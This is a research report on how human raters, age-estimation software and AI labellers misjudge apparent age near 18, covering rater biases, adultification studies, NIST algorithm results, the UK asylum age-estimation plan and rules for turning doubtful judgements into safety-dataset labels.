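Guesses were biased towards the middle of the age range, about a year and a half too high for the youngest faces and about a year and a half too low for the oldest. At age 18, the bias on the fitted line is a year or less.

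Guesses also leaned towards the age of the previous face. This effect was largest, at 3.3 years, when the previous face was about 31 years older or younger. The fitted curve implies that a 17-year-old would look about 1.7 years too old when shown after a 27-year-old, and about 1.7 years too young after a 7-year-old. The curve combines clear and covered faces, and the effect was weaker for the clear ones.

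Clifford and colleagues say that the two biases together explain around 95% of the variance in age estimates. That figure can't apply to the error in individual guesses, because the biases shift estimates by at most three or four years, only a small part of the typical error of eight to eleven years. Most of the error must come from differences between individual faces and individual raters.

The previous face affects how a rater judges the next one. If every rater sees the images in the same order, they all share this error, and averaging their labels does not remove it. If each rater sees a different random order, most of the error becomes scatter, which averaging reduces. The effect is an error even for a wholly synthetic figure, because the same picture would get a different label at another place in the queue.

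Age guesses tend towards the middle of the range, which may explain why studies disagree about whether young people look too old or too young. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* reports that people overestimate the ages of young adults by about four years and underestimate those of old adults by about five. By contrast, the Dartmouth raters and Polastro's respondents tended to underestimate the ages of the oldest people in their sets.

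Bridgewater and Yates (2025), in *Adults’ perceptions of children’s age*, found that adults err in the opposite direction with younger children. They collected 15,702 ratings from 400 college students of headshots of 245 children, taken at ages 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The students, who could answer anything from 1 to 20, guessed nearly two years too high for the four-year-olds and about eight months too high for the twelve-year-olds. A tendency to guess towards the middle fits the large error at four, but it doesn't explain why the students also overestimated the twelve-year-olds' ages.

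If this explanation is right, the mistakes raters make depend partly on which images they are shown together. Raters will tend to guess too low for a woman of twenty in a batch that runs from small children to young adults, because she is near the top of the range, and too high for a boy of seventeen in a batch of people of all ages, because he is near the bottom. There is little direct evidence for this. Clifford and colleagues showed one block of faces aged 7 to 38 and another aged 39 to 70, and faces of about 38 looked younger in the younger block, but only when part of the image was covered.

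### The rater's age, sex and ethnic group

Several studies have found that young adults judge the ages of other young adults more accurately than those of older people. Thorley includes among these a 2012 study by Voelkle and colleagues, in which young adults estimated the ages of people aged 19 to 80 with an average error of 5.9 years. Part of this advantage may arise because older faces are harder for everyone to judge. Clifford and colleagues tested students and a second group of raters aged 34 to 59. Both groups were generally more accurate with younger faces, though the difference was smaller in the second group. Both also showed the same two biases to about the same degree.

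The adult findings suggest that students might make good raters of people around 18, but none of these studies tested that. For children's faces, Ferguson and Wilkinson found no relation between accuracy and the rater's age or sex, in a group aged 17 to 82. Bridgewater and Yates found a small effect of the rater's sex. Women guessed higher ages than men for children up to about nine, and men guessed higher for older children. At age twelve, the difference was roughly a seventh of a year.

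Raters also seem to be less accurate with faces from another ethnic group. Thorley reports that Dehon and Brédart (2001) found White participants estimated the ages of White strangers more accurately than those of Black strangers, and guessed too high for both. In Thorley's own second experiment, participants were again less accurate with faces of another race. Their accuracy was unrelated to how much contact they had with the other group, so lack of practice may not explain the difference.

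These studies used young to middle-aged adult faces, so they don't show that the same loss of accuracy occurs with teenagers. Bridgewater and Yates did not find that raters judged children of their own ethnic group more accurately, but the ethnic groups of the raters and children overlapped too little for a proper test.

When raters guess a group's ages less accurately but without bias, they mistake more of its minors for adults and more of its adults for minors. For example, if the standard deviation of their guesses rose from 2 to 2.5 years, the share of sixteen-year-olds they took for adults would rise from 16% to 21%, and the share of twenty-year-olds they took for minors would rise about as much.

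### Sex, make-up and image quality

The most relevant figures for a cut-off at 18 come from alcohol sales. In a 2001 study that Clifford and colleagues cite, alcohol sellers judged 38% of sixteen-year-old boys and 56% of sixteen-year-old girls to be at least 18. An unbiased lay rater with the 2.3-year spread assumed earlier would misjudge only 19% of sixteen-year-olds this way. If the sellers' judgments had the same spread, the boys looked about 1.3 years older than they were, and the girls about 2.3 years older.

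The sex difference fits findings on younger children. In the ratings that Bridgewater and Yates collected, boys looked slightly older than girls until about five and a half, and girls looked older from then on, by about 0.6 years at twelve. Girls usually reach puberty earlier, and puberty seems to account for much of the gap. When they added the twelve-year-olds' own reports of their development to the analysis, children further into puberty looked older, and sex on its own no longer made a significant difference.

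Make-up and face masks appear to raise judged age. In *Your ID, please?*, 68 observers estimated the ages of women aged 18 to 21, some of them wearing make-up, a face mask or both. Over all conditions, 53 observers guessed more than a year too high on average, seven more than a year too low, and eight came within a year. More observers guessed too high when the women wore make-up or a mask. Every woman in these trials was an adult, so an upward error could not produce a wrong label at 18. The trials did not test whether make-up adds as much to the apparent age of a fifteen-year-old, which is what matters for missed minors.

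The evidence on clothing is mostly testimony. Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues report that police staff found age harder to judge when clothes or make-up made someone look younger or older, or when a person's face and body seemed to be of different ages. Staff who notice such a mismatch may allow for it, but nobody has measured how far their guesses shift.

Facial expression also affects the accuracy of age estimates, according to *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, and most researchers avoid the problem by using neutral faces. People in generated pictures often smile, so accuracy measured on neutral photographs may not apply to them.

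Hiding part of the face mainly makes age estimates less accurate. Thorley had 198 young adults judge the ages of 32 White men in their twenties, forties, sixties and eighties, and edited the pictures to add a hat, sunglasses or both. Sunglasses raised the average error from 7.2 to 8.1 years, while a hat made no difference. Ferguson and Wilkinson found that people answered 35% of questions correctly for colour photographs of children and 22% for black-and-white ones, although only five of their thirty pictures were black and white.

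### Adultification in human judgements

Adultification is the tendency to see Black children as older or less childlike than other children of the same age. Safety labeling has to separate these two perceptions, because how old a child looks can change a label of "minor", but how innocent or responsible the child seems should not.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Essence of Innocence* (Goff, Jackson and colleagues, 2014). In one of its studies, 59 students, nearly all of them White, each saw photographs of eight boys aged 10 to 17, who were all Black, all White or all Latino. Each photograph came with a story in which the boy was suspected of either a misdemeanour, such as shoplifting, or a felony, such as arson. The students guessed the boy's age and separately rated how responsible he was for his actions. Sixty police officers later did a similar task with twelve stories. The table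 shows how many years too high each group guessed, on average.

| Boys shown | Students, misdemeanour | Students, felony | Police, misdemeanour | Police, felony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.19 | 4.53 | 2.46 | 4.59 |
| White | 2.78 | 2.57 | 0.41 | −0.86 |
| Latino | 2.58 | 2.42 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Goff and colleagues point out that an error of 4.5 years would make a Black boy of thirteen and a half look like a legal adult. That figure comes from one condition, in which raters believed the boy was suspected of a felony. When the alleged crime was minor, students did not guess higher ages for Black boys than for White boys, but police officers guessed about two years higher. People who label images for a safety test are not told about a crime, so the felony results are a poor guide to their errors.

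The samples were also small. About 20 students judged the Black boys, and the spread of their answers means the true average error for felonies could be anywhere from roughly 2.6 to 6.4 years. Each group of boys had only eight pictures. *Asymmetric contextual effects in age perception* warns that estimates from a few faces may reflect those particular people. One or two boys who looked old for their age could have shifted a group's average noticeably. The researchers matched the pictures for attractiveness and for how typical the boys looked of their race, but they don't report checking how old the boys looked without a crime story.

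Raters who guessed a higher age also tended to assign more blame, but the two judgements were distinct. The correlation was 0.28 among students and 0.46 among police, so one judgement accounted for about 8% and 21% of the variation in the other, respectively. A study of blame therefore provides little evidence about errors in age labels.

Much of the work that people cite on adultification measured something other than age from a photograph:

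- Rattan, Levine and colleagues (2012), in *Race and the Fragility of the Legal Distinction between Juveniles and Adults*, found that bringing a Black rather than a White young offender to mind led people to see juveniles in general as closer to adults in culpability. Nobody estimated an age.
- Georgetown Law Center on Gender Justice & Opportunity's *Girlhood Interrupted* (2024) reports that adults see Black girls as less innocent and more adult-like than white girls, especially between 5 and 14. As Bridgewater and Yates object, the 325 adults in this survey, first published in 2017, answered questions about imagined girls. One question did ask whether Black or white girls seem older than their age, but general beliefs may not govern what people see in a particular face.

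Later studies that did use photographs give weaker or mixed results. Cooke and Halberstadt (2021) showed 152 parents pictures of 20 Black and 20 white children aged 10 to 13 and found no evidence that the Black children looked older. However, the parents wrongly saw anger more often in Black children than in white children (NC State University, 2021), and they were more likely to make this mistake the older they thought a Black child was (Reynolds, 2021). Perceived age can therefore be associated with a harsher reading of a child even without evidence that one group looks older on average.

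Bridgewater and Yates also describe a small 2023 pilot in which 44 students judged the ages of twelve-year-olds from full-body pictures. Average guesses ranged from 10.7 for less developed white boys to 14.3 for more developed white girls. Physical maturity also affected guesses for Black children of both sexes, but the highest guesses were for white girls, which is not the pattern expected from adultification.

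The results of Bridgewater and Yates are harder to interpret because their published coefficients don't fit their description of the findings. They report that raters took Black children to be younger than other children until about six, and older after that. But with perceived skin tone held constant, the estimated difference at twelve between Black children and the average of all groups is 0.02 years (standard error 0.29). The term for change with age is negative, which would mean that Black children looked older at four and that the gap had closed by twelve. In their separate analysis of the four-year-olds, children with darker skin looked older, which agrees with the coefficients. On either reading, the gap at twelve is about half a year at most, far below the figures for suspected felons.

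It is reasonable to conclude that people who believe a Black boy has committed a serious crime can see him as several years older than he is. We lack evidence that raters who see only a face generally make errors that large. The later photographic studies included no one over thirteen, so they don't show what happens at sixteen or seventeen.

### Adultification in language and image models

Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested language models and image generators separately for the same bias. Only the image generator tests measured age.

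The language models rated, from 1 to 5, how well traits such as "defiant" and "mature" described girls of different races. All but one of the models gave Black girls higher ratings than White girls. The average gap was 0.62 points, but the models also rated Black girls 0.43 points higher on traits such as "kind", so only about 0.2 points was specific to adultification. In a second test, a model invented profiles for two girls with names typical of different races and assigned an outcome to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the harsher school punishment to the Black girl more often, by 16 percentage points. Both tests measured judgements about character and treatment. The models saw no pictures and did not estimate anyone's age, so this bias cannot be converted into years.

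Castleman and Korolova asked four image generators for pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18, and collected 360 images from each generator. They recruited 192 people in the US, balanced by race and gender, to estimate the ages shown, and obtained six estimates per image. The table shows the average estimate for Black figures minus the average for White figures, in years.

| Requested age | Meta | Stable Diffusion | Playground | FLUX |
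|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 14 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
| 18 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

At a requested age of 18, the Black figures looked two to three and a half years older in three of the four systems, and all three differences were statistically significant. At 10 and 14, the direction of the difference varied. None of the differences for FLUX was significant, not even the gap of 2.7 years. The annotators also scored the figures' clothing, but those scores are not evidence about age.

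A gap in these estimates could arise because the generator drew older-looking Black figures or because the annotators read Black faces as older. The figures have no recorded age to check against. If annotators simply added a fixed number of years to every Black face, the differences would be similar across systems, but they range from −2.7 to 3.5. The generators must therefore contribute something, though the annotators may too. Software that estimates age could replace the annotators, but its errors also differ between demographic groups.

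### Which labels cross the cut-off

A bias in guessing age changes a label only if it moves the guess across 18. Suppose again that guesses have a standard deviation of two years. If raters see everyone as two years too old, they will still almost never take a ten-year-old for an adult. For fifteen-year-olds, the share they take for adults rises from 7% to 31%. But the same bias makes raters less likely to mistake a nineteen-year-old for a minor.

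| Influence | Likely effect near 18 | Faces in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the middle of the range | Misses minors in a set that runs to old age; flags young adults in a set made up mostly of children | Ages 4 to 70, in different studies |
| Previous face | Either way, towards that face's age | Ages 7 to 70 |
| Rater of a different age | More errors both ways | Adults; no effect found for ages 0 to 16 |
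| Face of another ethnic group | More errors both ways | Adults only |
| Girl rather than boy | Misses girls more often | Sixteen-year-olds, and children up to 12 |
| Make-up or face mask | Would miss minors if it works as it does in adults | Women aged 18 to 21 only |
| Sunglasses | More errors; direction unclear | Men aged 20 to 85 only |
| Black rather than White child | Misses Black boys when raters suspect a serious crime; otherwise uncertain | Boys aged 10 to 17; later studies stop at 13 |

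Results for adults may not apply to teenagers, because the visible signs of age are different. Thorley reviews evidence that wrinkles around the eyes are among the strongest cues to an adult's age, which may be why sunglasses made the men's ages harder to judge. Sixteen-year-olds don't have these wrinkles, so sunglasses would not hide the same cue. But large eyes help people recognise a child, so sunglasses might make a young teenager look older as well as making their age harder to judge. Testing this would require photographs of teenagers with known dates of birth.

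## Age-estimation software and AI models as labellers

Clifford and colleagues found that human raters' age estimates are biased toward the age of the previous face. Age-estimation software avoids this bias because it gives the same picture the same estimate wherever it appears in a queue. It also labels large collections cheaply. Whether it labels boundary cases better than people do depends on the ages in its training data, the photographs it receives and the cut-off applied to its estimates.

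### From photograph to label

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual stages of age estimation. A detector finds the face. A neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) converts the face into a list of numbers, called features, and estimates an age from them. A rule then compares the estimate with a cut-off. Online age checks also test whether a live person is in front of the camera, but labelling stored images does not involve this test.

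Face detection can fail before the software estimates an age. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, made 56,000 faces with eight image generators and replaced every picture in which their detector found no face. With neutral requests, they rejected less than 2% of each generator's pictures. When they asked for a fearful person, they rejected 29.1% from one generator and 20.7% from another, because the figures often covered their faces with their hands. If an evaluator drops such pictures, the remaining set no longer represents what the generator produces.

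Some software estimates age in years, sometimes with a margin of error, while other software gives only an age group. Wei and colleagues used the free classifier FairFace and sorted its answers into groups that included 10–19 and 20–39. These groups suit a study of how often generators draw old people, but they cannot be used to label minors because the 10–19 group includes adults of 18 and 19.

Estimates also vary between photographs of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known test of this software, tried it on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who photographed himself daily in the same pose. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first six algorithms nearly always overestimated his age, by about five years. In the August 2025 update, which covers 33 algorithms,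 the estimate changed by one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. Averaging over many photographs would smooth out the daily changes but not remove the five-year overestimate, just as averaging over raters does not remove the error they share.

### Recorded ages and guessed ages in training

An age estimator learns from pictures labelled with ages. If its developers train it to minimise squared error, its ideal estimate for a new face is the average age label of similar-looking training faces. The meaning of that average depends on where the labels came from.

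Suppose the training set contains 100 real women who look like the woman at the party. Their average recorded age is 21, but viewers guess 19 on average. An estimator that works correctly should output 21 if it was trained on the recorded ages and 19 if it was trained on the guesses. The two-year gap is the viewers' shared bias, which an estimator trained on their guesses also learns.

The APPA-REAL dataset can be used to study the gap between how old people look and how old they are, because each of its 7,591 photographs has both a recorded age and an average of many people's guesses. Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), who built it, trained a network to predict apparent age, then added a step to predict how far the recorded age differed from it. Together, the two steps estimated recorded age well, so the gap is at least partly predictable from the picture.

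The estimator trained on recorded ages is the natural choice for a real person. For a wholly synthetic figure, the estimator trained on guesses of age comes closer to what the label is supposed to record. The estimator trained on recorded ages still produces a number for the woman at the party, but that number reflects the ages of real people in its training set who resemble her.

The training set must also include enough people of the relevant ages. *DeepUAge* (Anda, Le-Khac and Scanlon, 2020) states that existing services worked satisfactorily for adults but "wholly inadequately" for minors. Its model, trained on a large set of under-age faces, had a mean absolute error of 2.73 years for minors. Newer software does better on many kinds of photograph, though the comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

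### NIST's results

NIST runs each algorithm on about eleven million official photographs with recorded ages. Hanaoka and colleagues give the mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24:

| Photographs | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| US arrest photographs | 1.9 years | 7.5 years |
| US immigration-office portraits | 2.2 years | 5.9 years |
| US border webcam pictures | 2.4 years | 5.7 years |
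| Visa photographs taken in Mexico | 2.6 years | 10.5 years |

The lowest errors are close to those of human raters in the 2014 study by Ratnayake and colleagues, but those raters judged people aged 10 to 19 from different photographs, so the comparison doesn't show whether software or people are more accurate. Error also depends heavily on the type of photograph. The algorithm with the 10.5-year error on visa photographs had an error of only 2.8 years on arrest photographs. An evaluator can therefore infer little about accuracy on generated images from a supplier's average error unless the supplier measured it on similar pictures.

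NIST's figures for minors mostly use a cut-off of 25 rather than 18, because shops and websites often ask anyone who seems younger than 25 for proof of age. NIST also uses "false positive" for an under-age person whom the software passes as old enough, which this report calls a false negative because the safety label has missed a minor.

At a cut-off of 25, the best algorithm in the August 2025 update passed 1.9% of seventeen-year-olds, and the worst passed 52%. These rates are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth, and they rise steeply with age. An algorithm from Regula passed 0.1% of fourteen-year-olds, 2.4% of seventeen-year-olds and 12% of twenty-year-olds. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate by May 2026 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. That figure also appears to be for seventeen-year-olds,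 in which case the best result had barely changed.

Among people aged 14 to 17 in the immigration-office portraits, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly judged a larger share of girls than of boys to be old enough. The alcohol sellers in the 2001 study also made this mistake more often with girls.

Region of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity, makes an even larger difference. One algorithm passed 6% of seventeen-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Accurate algorithms also have gaps. Regula's passed no Eastern European boys of that age, 3% of West African boys and 7% of East African girls. The gap is sometimes reversed. An algorithm from Dermalog passed 31% of Eastern European girls and 13% of East African girls.

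These results give little information about a cut-off of 18, where a label of "minor" changes. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, calculated the rates at 18 from the data behind NIST's charts for one algorithm, which the German company Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The algorithm estimated that more than a third of sixteen-year-olds in the immigration-office portraits were over 18, as were more than two thirds of those in the border pictures.

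Most of the border estimates must have been too high, typically by more than a year. If they had scattered evenly around the recorded age, fewer than half of the sixteen-year-olds could have been placed above 18. With a similar bias, many boundary cases in a set of generated pictures with uneven light and turned heads would be labelled "adult".

### What a safety margin does

With a cut-off above 18, the software misses fewer minors but flags more adults. The table shows both effects for three algorithms, using NIST's figures for the immigration-office portraits.

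| Algorithm and cut-off | 17-year-olds passed | 20-year-olds flagged | Adults aged 18–71 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, 25 | 2.4% | 88% | 13% |
| Regula, 28 | 0.5% | 97% | 19% |
| Yoti, 25 | 6.7% | 76% | 9% |
| Yoti, 28 | 1.9% | 93% | 15% |
| Viante, 25 | 37% | 31% | 4% |
| Viante, 28 | 9.5% | 72% | 11% |

The share of adults flagged in the last column looks modest because most people aged 18 to 71 are well over 25. The share is much higher among 20-year-olds, and better software cannot reduce it, since even a perfect estimator would flag all of them as under 25.

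A shop can accept this because a flagged customer can show a passport and still buy the wine. The woman at the party has no passport, so if an evaluator turns every estimate below 25 into a "minor" label, that label is final. Suppose a batch of 100 generated figures contains 20 that look seventeen and 80 that look twenty, and the software performs on them as Regula's does on real people. It would flag nearly all of the 20, but also about 70 of the 80, so only about 22% of the "minor" labels would be right. A margin is useful for deciding which pictures people should look at, but it is a poor way to produce the final label.

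A margin can widen the relative gap between groups even as it reduces the number of minors who pass. Lighthouse Reports found that, with Cognitec's software and a cut-off of 18, a sixteen-year-old born in West Africa was more than twice as likely to pass as one born in Eastern Europe. With a cut-off of 24, the ratio was more than ten to one, although far fewer in either group passed.

Raising the cut-off age can shrink the difference between two groups' error rates while increasing their ratio. Suppose age estimates for each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years, and the software overestimates one group's age by two years on average. At a cut-off of 18, it passes 50% of sixteen-year-olds in that group and 25% in the other. At a cut-off of 24, it passes 2.3% and 0.4%. The difference falls from 25 percentage points to about two, but the ratio rises from two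 to about six. The difference matters to someone concerned with how many children the software misses, while the ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors fall on the two groups.

### Why the best algorithm depends on the use

Mean absolute error does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but software misses a minor only when its age estimate is too high, or much too high if the cut-off is 25. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore warn against using this measure to choose software for age checks.

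In their tables, an algorithm from the Czech Technical University had an average error of 2.4 years on immigration-office portraits of people aged 18 to 24, and one from the company Idemia had an average error of 2.6 years. But at a cut-off of 25, the Czech algorithm passed 5.1% of seventeen-year-olds and Idemia's passed 1.9%. An evaluator who chose the algorithm with the smaller average error would have let through more than twice as many seventeen-year-olds.

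The Viante algorithm in the table above has an average error of 5.0 years on these portraits. At a cut-off of 25, it passes more than a third of seventeen-year-olds. It also flags the fewest adults, so it would rank first on that measure alone. Comparing algorithms at the same cut-off is therefore unfair. It is better to set each algorithm's cut-off so that all of them miss the same share of minors, and then count the adults each one flags.

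How algorithms rank also depends on the mix of people and pictures they are tested on. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported that an algorithm from the company ROC had one of the ten lowest average errors for most demographic groups, but came 25th for false positives among people aged 17 to 22. *NIST age estimation results* (Singal, 2026) lists demographics, image resolution, the cut-off and the weight given to each age among the factors that affect an algorithm's rank. For a safety label, the relevant ranking would come from tests on pictures like those the generator produces, with most of the people between about 15 and 22.

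General vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words, need their own tests because NIST's figures apply only to the particular software that developers submitted for testing. "How old does she look?" and "Is she a minor?" might lead a model to classify the same borderline case differently, so an evaluator should test the exact question on photographs with recorded ages before using the answers as labels.

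### Human biases in software

Ganel, Sofer and Goodale compared people with a large sample of the leading age-estimation systems of the time in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated in current AI technology* (2022). The software made the same kinds of error as the people, but larger ones. Both overestimated the ages of smiling faces, the software by more. The software's accuracy also fell more sharply than people's for older faces and for women's faces.

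One explanation is that people and software use the same visual cues. A smile creases the skin around the eyes, and a system trained only on recorded ages, with no human guesses, could still learn to treat those creases as a sign of age. Ganel and colleagues concluded that the human errors come largely from visual cues rather than from preconceptions about age.

The study dates from 2022, so the size of the gap it found between people and software may well be out of date. It also used adult faces, so it doesn't show what happens at seventeen. Ratnayake and colleagues had found software slightly better than people on faces aged 10 to 19. The study's finding that people and software err in the same direction will probably last longer, and it is a problem for anyone who uses software to check human labels. If a smile makes the woman at the party look older to both the raters and the software,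 both will call her an adult, and their shared error will look like confirmation.

### Is the labeller wrong, or the image?

When a labeller's answer differs from the reference answer for a generated face, the labeller may have misread the picture, or the generator may have drawn something other than what the reference answer describes. Wei and colleagues had this problem when they tested FairFace on generated faces. They asked the eight generators for people of stated ages, using words such as "teenager" and "young", and treated those words as the correct answers. FairFace's mistakes were nearly all between neighbouring age groups. The researchers looked at the pictures and found that teenagers and young adults were often "visually indistinguishable", so they attributed the mistakes to the images rather than the classifier.

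That is plausible, but they tested it only by eye. They recruited 19 people to judge generated faces, but asked them about race, not age. The requested age is also a weak reference answer, because a generator asked for a teenager may draw someone who looks 25. In that case, FairFace's answer of "20–39" would be correct but scored as an error. Even with a perfect generator, some confusion would remain, because nobody can reliably tell a figure meant to be nineteen from one meant to be twenty.

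A panel that estimated the ages without seeing the requests could tell these cases apart. If nearly everyone thought a figure requested as a teenager looked 25, the generator had not followed the request. If nearly everyone thought the figure looked 15 and FairFace answered "20–39", the classifier was wrong. If the panel split, the picture would be a boundary case.

In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) had people and a network label the same pictures. They asked 31 adults to sort the pictures of people in CIFAR-100, a well-known collection of very small photographs, into man, woman, boy, girl and baby. The participants often labelled girls as women but far less often labelled women as girls. The network made both mistakes.

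People and the network erred in different ways, so the blurred pictures can't be the whole explanation, and part of the error must come from the labellers. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that many of the women in the collection wear bikinis, so the network may have learned to use swimwear as a sign of adulthood and then mistaken clothed women for girls. They did not test this explanation. The human errors are more worrying for a safety label because each girl labelled as a woman is a missed minor, whereas some of the network's errors would cancel out in a total.

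The same study also has evidence that the images themselves were hard to label. About a third of the pictures appeared twice, and 17% of the repeats got a different label from the same person. Carelessness explains little of this, because participants who reviewed 100 of their answers found at most two slips. For one picture of a boy, 71% of the participants changed their answer. If people chose at random between two labels for ambiguous pictures and were consistent on the rest, a rate of 17% would mean that about a third of the pictures were ambiguous. But many of the changes may have been between boy and girl, so the 17% is not a rate of switching between minor and adult. The "correct" labels are no more reliable, since earlier annotators supplied them by eye and nobody had dates of birth.

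### The UK's plan for asylum cases

The British government is testing this software during 2026 and plans to introduce it in 2027 for use on people whose ages nobody can document. Immigration officers at the border must decide whether to treat someone who claims to be a child as one. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide that the interior ministry published on 29 May, describes the current rule. An officer who doubts the claim may treat the person as an adult only if a second officer independently agrees that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. Anyone else whose age is in doubt is treated as a child until a local authority has investigated further.

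POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, points out that a child mistaken for an adult can lose safeguarding protections, while an adult mistaken for a child may be housed with children and put them at risk.

Officers' age judgements could be much more accurate. In the year to March 2026, they assessed more than 6,400 people who claimed to be children and found 43% to be adults, according to Winson (2026). *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites an official inspection of 100 earlier decisions. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in that sample whom officers had treated as adults, and found 22 of them to be children. Refugee organisations counted at least 326 children initially treated as adults in the second half of 2025.

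The figure of 22 out of 29 strongly suggests that officers often mistake children for adults, even under a rule meant to prevent it. It is not a general error rate for officers, because it leaves out everyone whose case never reached a local authority and doesn't show how often officers took adults for children. The later decisions were more thorough, but they were also judgements rather than confirmed dates of birth.

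The Home Office says that the best systems have an error of about 2.5 years at the boundary between 16 and 18. If errors of that size were spread evenly around the true age, the software would estimate about 32% of sixteen-year-olds to be 18 or over, taking their average age as sixteen and a half. Lighthouse Reports calculated a similar rate for Cognitec, the supplier the Home Office chose, on good office portraits, and about twice that rate on border pictures, which may be closer to what officers will take on a quayside.

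A leaked Home Office report from April 2025, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, contains similar warnings. The ministry tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. The best algorithm, which may have been Cognitec's, estimated the average seventeen-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for men from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and its average error for girls from the region was 4.6 years. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages officers questioned in 2025. The ministry had first-encounter photographs of only about 500 people, and these were "routinely worse" than later ones. It could not tell whether the poor estimates came from the photographs or from the effects of the journey on people's faces.

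Cognitec replied that every algorithm in NIST's test is biased and that its own has low bias compared with others of similar accuracy. NIST's August 2025 results for an earlier Cognitec algorithm partly support this. Of the four algorithms that passed fewer than 3% of seventeen-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's varied least between regions for boys. But when NIST compared girls and boys from three of the regions, two of the other algorithms varied less than Cognitec's.

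The government's main answer to the critics is that officers will make every decision and use the software to test their own judgement. They will still give people the benefit of the doubt. The guide also says that a margin above 18 could mirror the "significantly over 18" rule, and the ministry has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the trials. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, one of the plan's critics, accepts that such software could help with initial decisions, as the immigration-law site EIN reports, but warns of serious problems.

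Jha objects more to the software's role in the first decision than to its accuracy. That decision determines whether someone enters the adult or the child system, usually before a lawyer is involved, and it can be challenged only through judicial review. Calling the tool "assistive" also keeps it outside most of the rules for high-risk AI. The government replies that officers remain responsible, but this does not address the timing, because a child can still be wrongly sent to adult accommodation when an officer makes the final decision.

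Whether the software improves officers' decisions depends on how often it makes the same mistakes they do. If an exhausted boy of sixteen looks twenty to both officers and the software also estimates his age as twenty, the estimate will make them more confident in a wrong decision. It helps only when the officers are wrong, the estimate differs from their judgement, and they change their minds because of it. The software's average error doesn't measure how often that happens. A useful trial would take photographs from first encounters, establish the ages later from documents where possible, and compare the decisions officers make with and without the estimate.

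## Rules that turn doubtful judgements into labels

British immigration officers follow a tie-break rule that gives people of doubtful age the benefit of the doubt. People who build safety datasets or moderate social media also follow tie-break rules, but these differ so much that one rater's opinion of a picture can lead to the label "minor" in one dataset and "adult" in another.

### The same ten judgements under four rules

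Suppose a rater looks at ten generated pictures of young women, including the woman at the party. For each picture, she estimates the probability that most viewers would take the figure for a minor. Her estimates are 90%, 85%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 45%, 40%, 30% and 10%, with the 55% for the woman at the party. An evaluator then turns the estimates into labels, counting anything between 20% and 80% as doubtful.

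The last two columns of the table give the errors to expect if her percentages are right, meaning, for example, that about 55% of the figures she rates at 55% pass for minors.

| Rule | "Minor" | "Adult" | Dropped | Minors missed | Adults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Treat doubt as child | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Treat doubt as adult | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
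| Exclude doubtful cases | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The first two rules label the woman at the party a minor, the third labels her an adult, and the fourth removes her picture from the dataset. The rater's judgements are the same under all four rules, but the number of "minor" labels ranges from two to nine.

The number of minors also depends on which answers count as doubtful. If the evaluator counts only answers from 40% to 60%, labelling doubtful cases as children gives eight minors instead of nine, and labelling them as adults gives four instead of two. If raters are told to treat "ambiguous" cases as children but aren't given a range, each rater has to decide what is ambiguous.

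The first rule produces the fewest errors, about three in ten, so it is the natural choice if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a minor is *k* times as bad as flagging an adult, the least harmful rule is to label a figure "minor" whenever the probability that it is a minor is above 1/(*k* + 1), which is 50% for *k* = 1 and 20% for *k* = 4. An evaluator who labels every figure above 20% "minor" has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that one missed minor is as bad as four flagged adults. Raising the threshold to 80% treats one flagged adult as being as bad as four missed minors.

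Excluding the doubtful cases seems to give the most accurate labels because it removes the seven pictures on which the rater was most likely to be wrong. It doesn't make her any better at judging age. The three remaining labels should contain about 0.35 errors on average, or 12%, compared with 30% under the first rule.

### How ICCWD handled disagreement

Kireev and colleagues combined two of these rules in their dataset of web images, the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset (ICCWD). Two annotators each followed the more-likely-than-not rule, and the researchers excluded the 63 images on which the annotators could not agree.

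Kireev and colleagues downloaded about 2.27 million images from a public collection of captioned web pictures, used software to remove those without people, and drew 10,000 at random from the remaining 951,217. Annotators could count a partly visible body or a blurred figure as a child if they could still recognise it as one.

Two of the researchers labelled the first 1,000 images separately and then discussed the ones on which they differed. They labelled the other 9,000 in the same way. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as overlooking a child in the background, and they corrected these. The rest were differences of opinion about someone's age. When discussion did not settle one, they marked the image "Disagreement".

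Discussion is a good way to fix oversights, such as a missed child in the background, because annotators can look again and check. It helps less when they disagree about apparent age. If one annotator thinks a girl looks sixteen, the other thinks she looks nineteen, and they settle on "child", the dataset records only "child", the same label it gives a picture of a toddler. Later users can't tell that the annotators disagreed, or whether the second one saw something new or just gave way.

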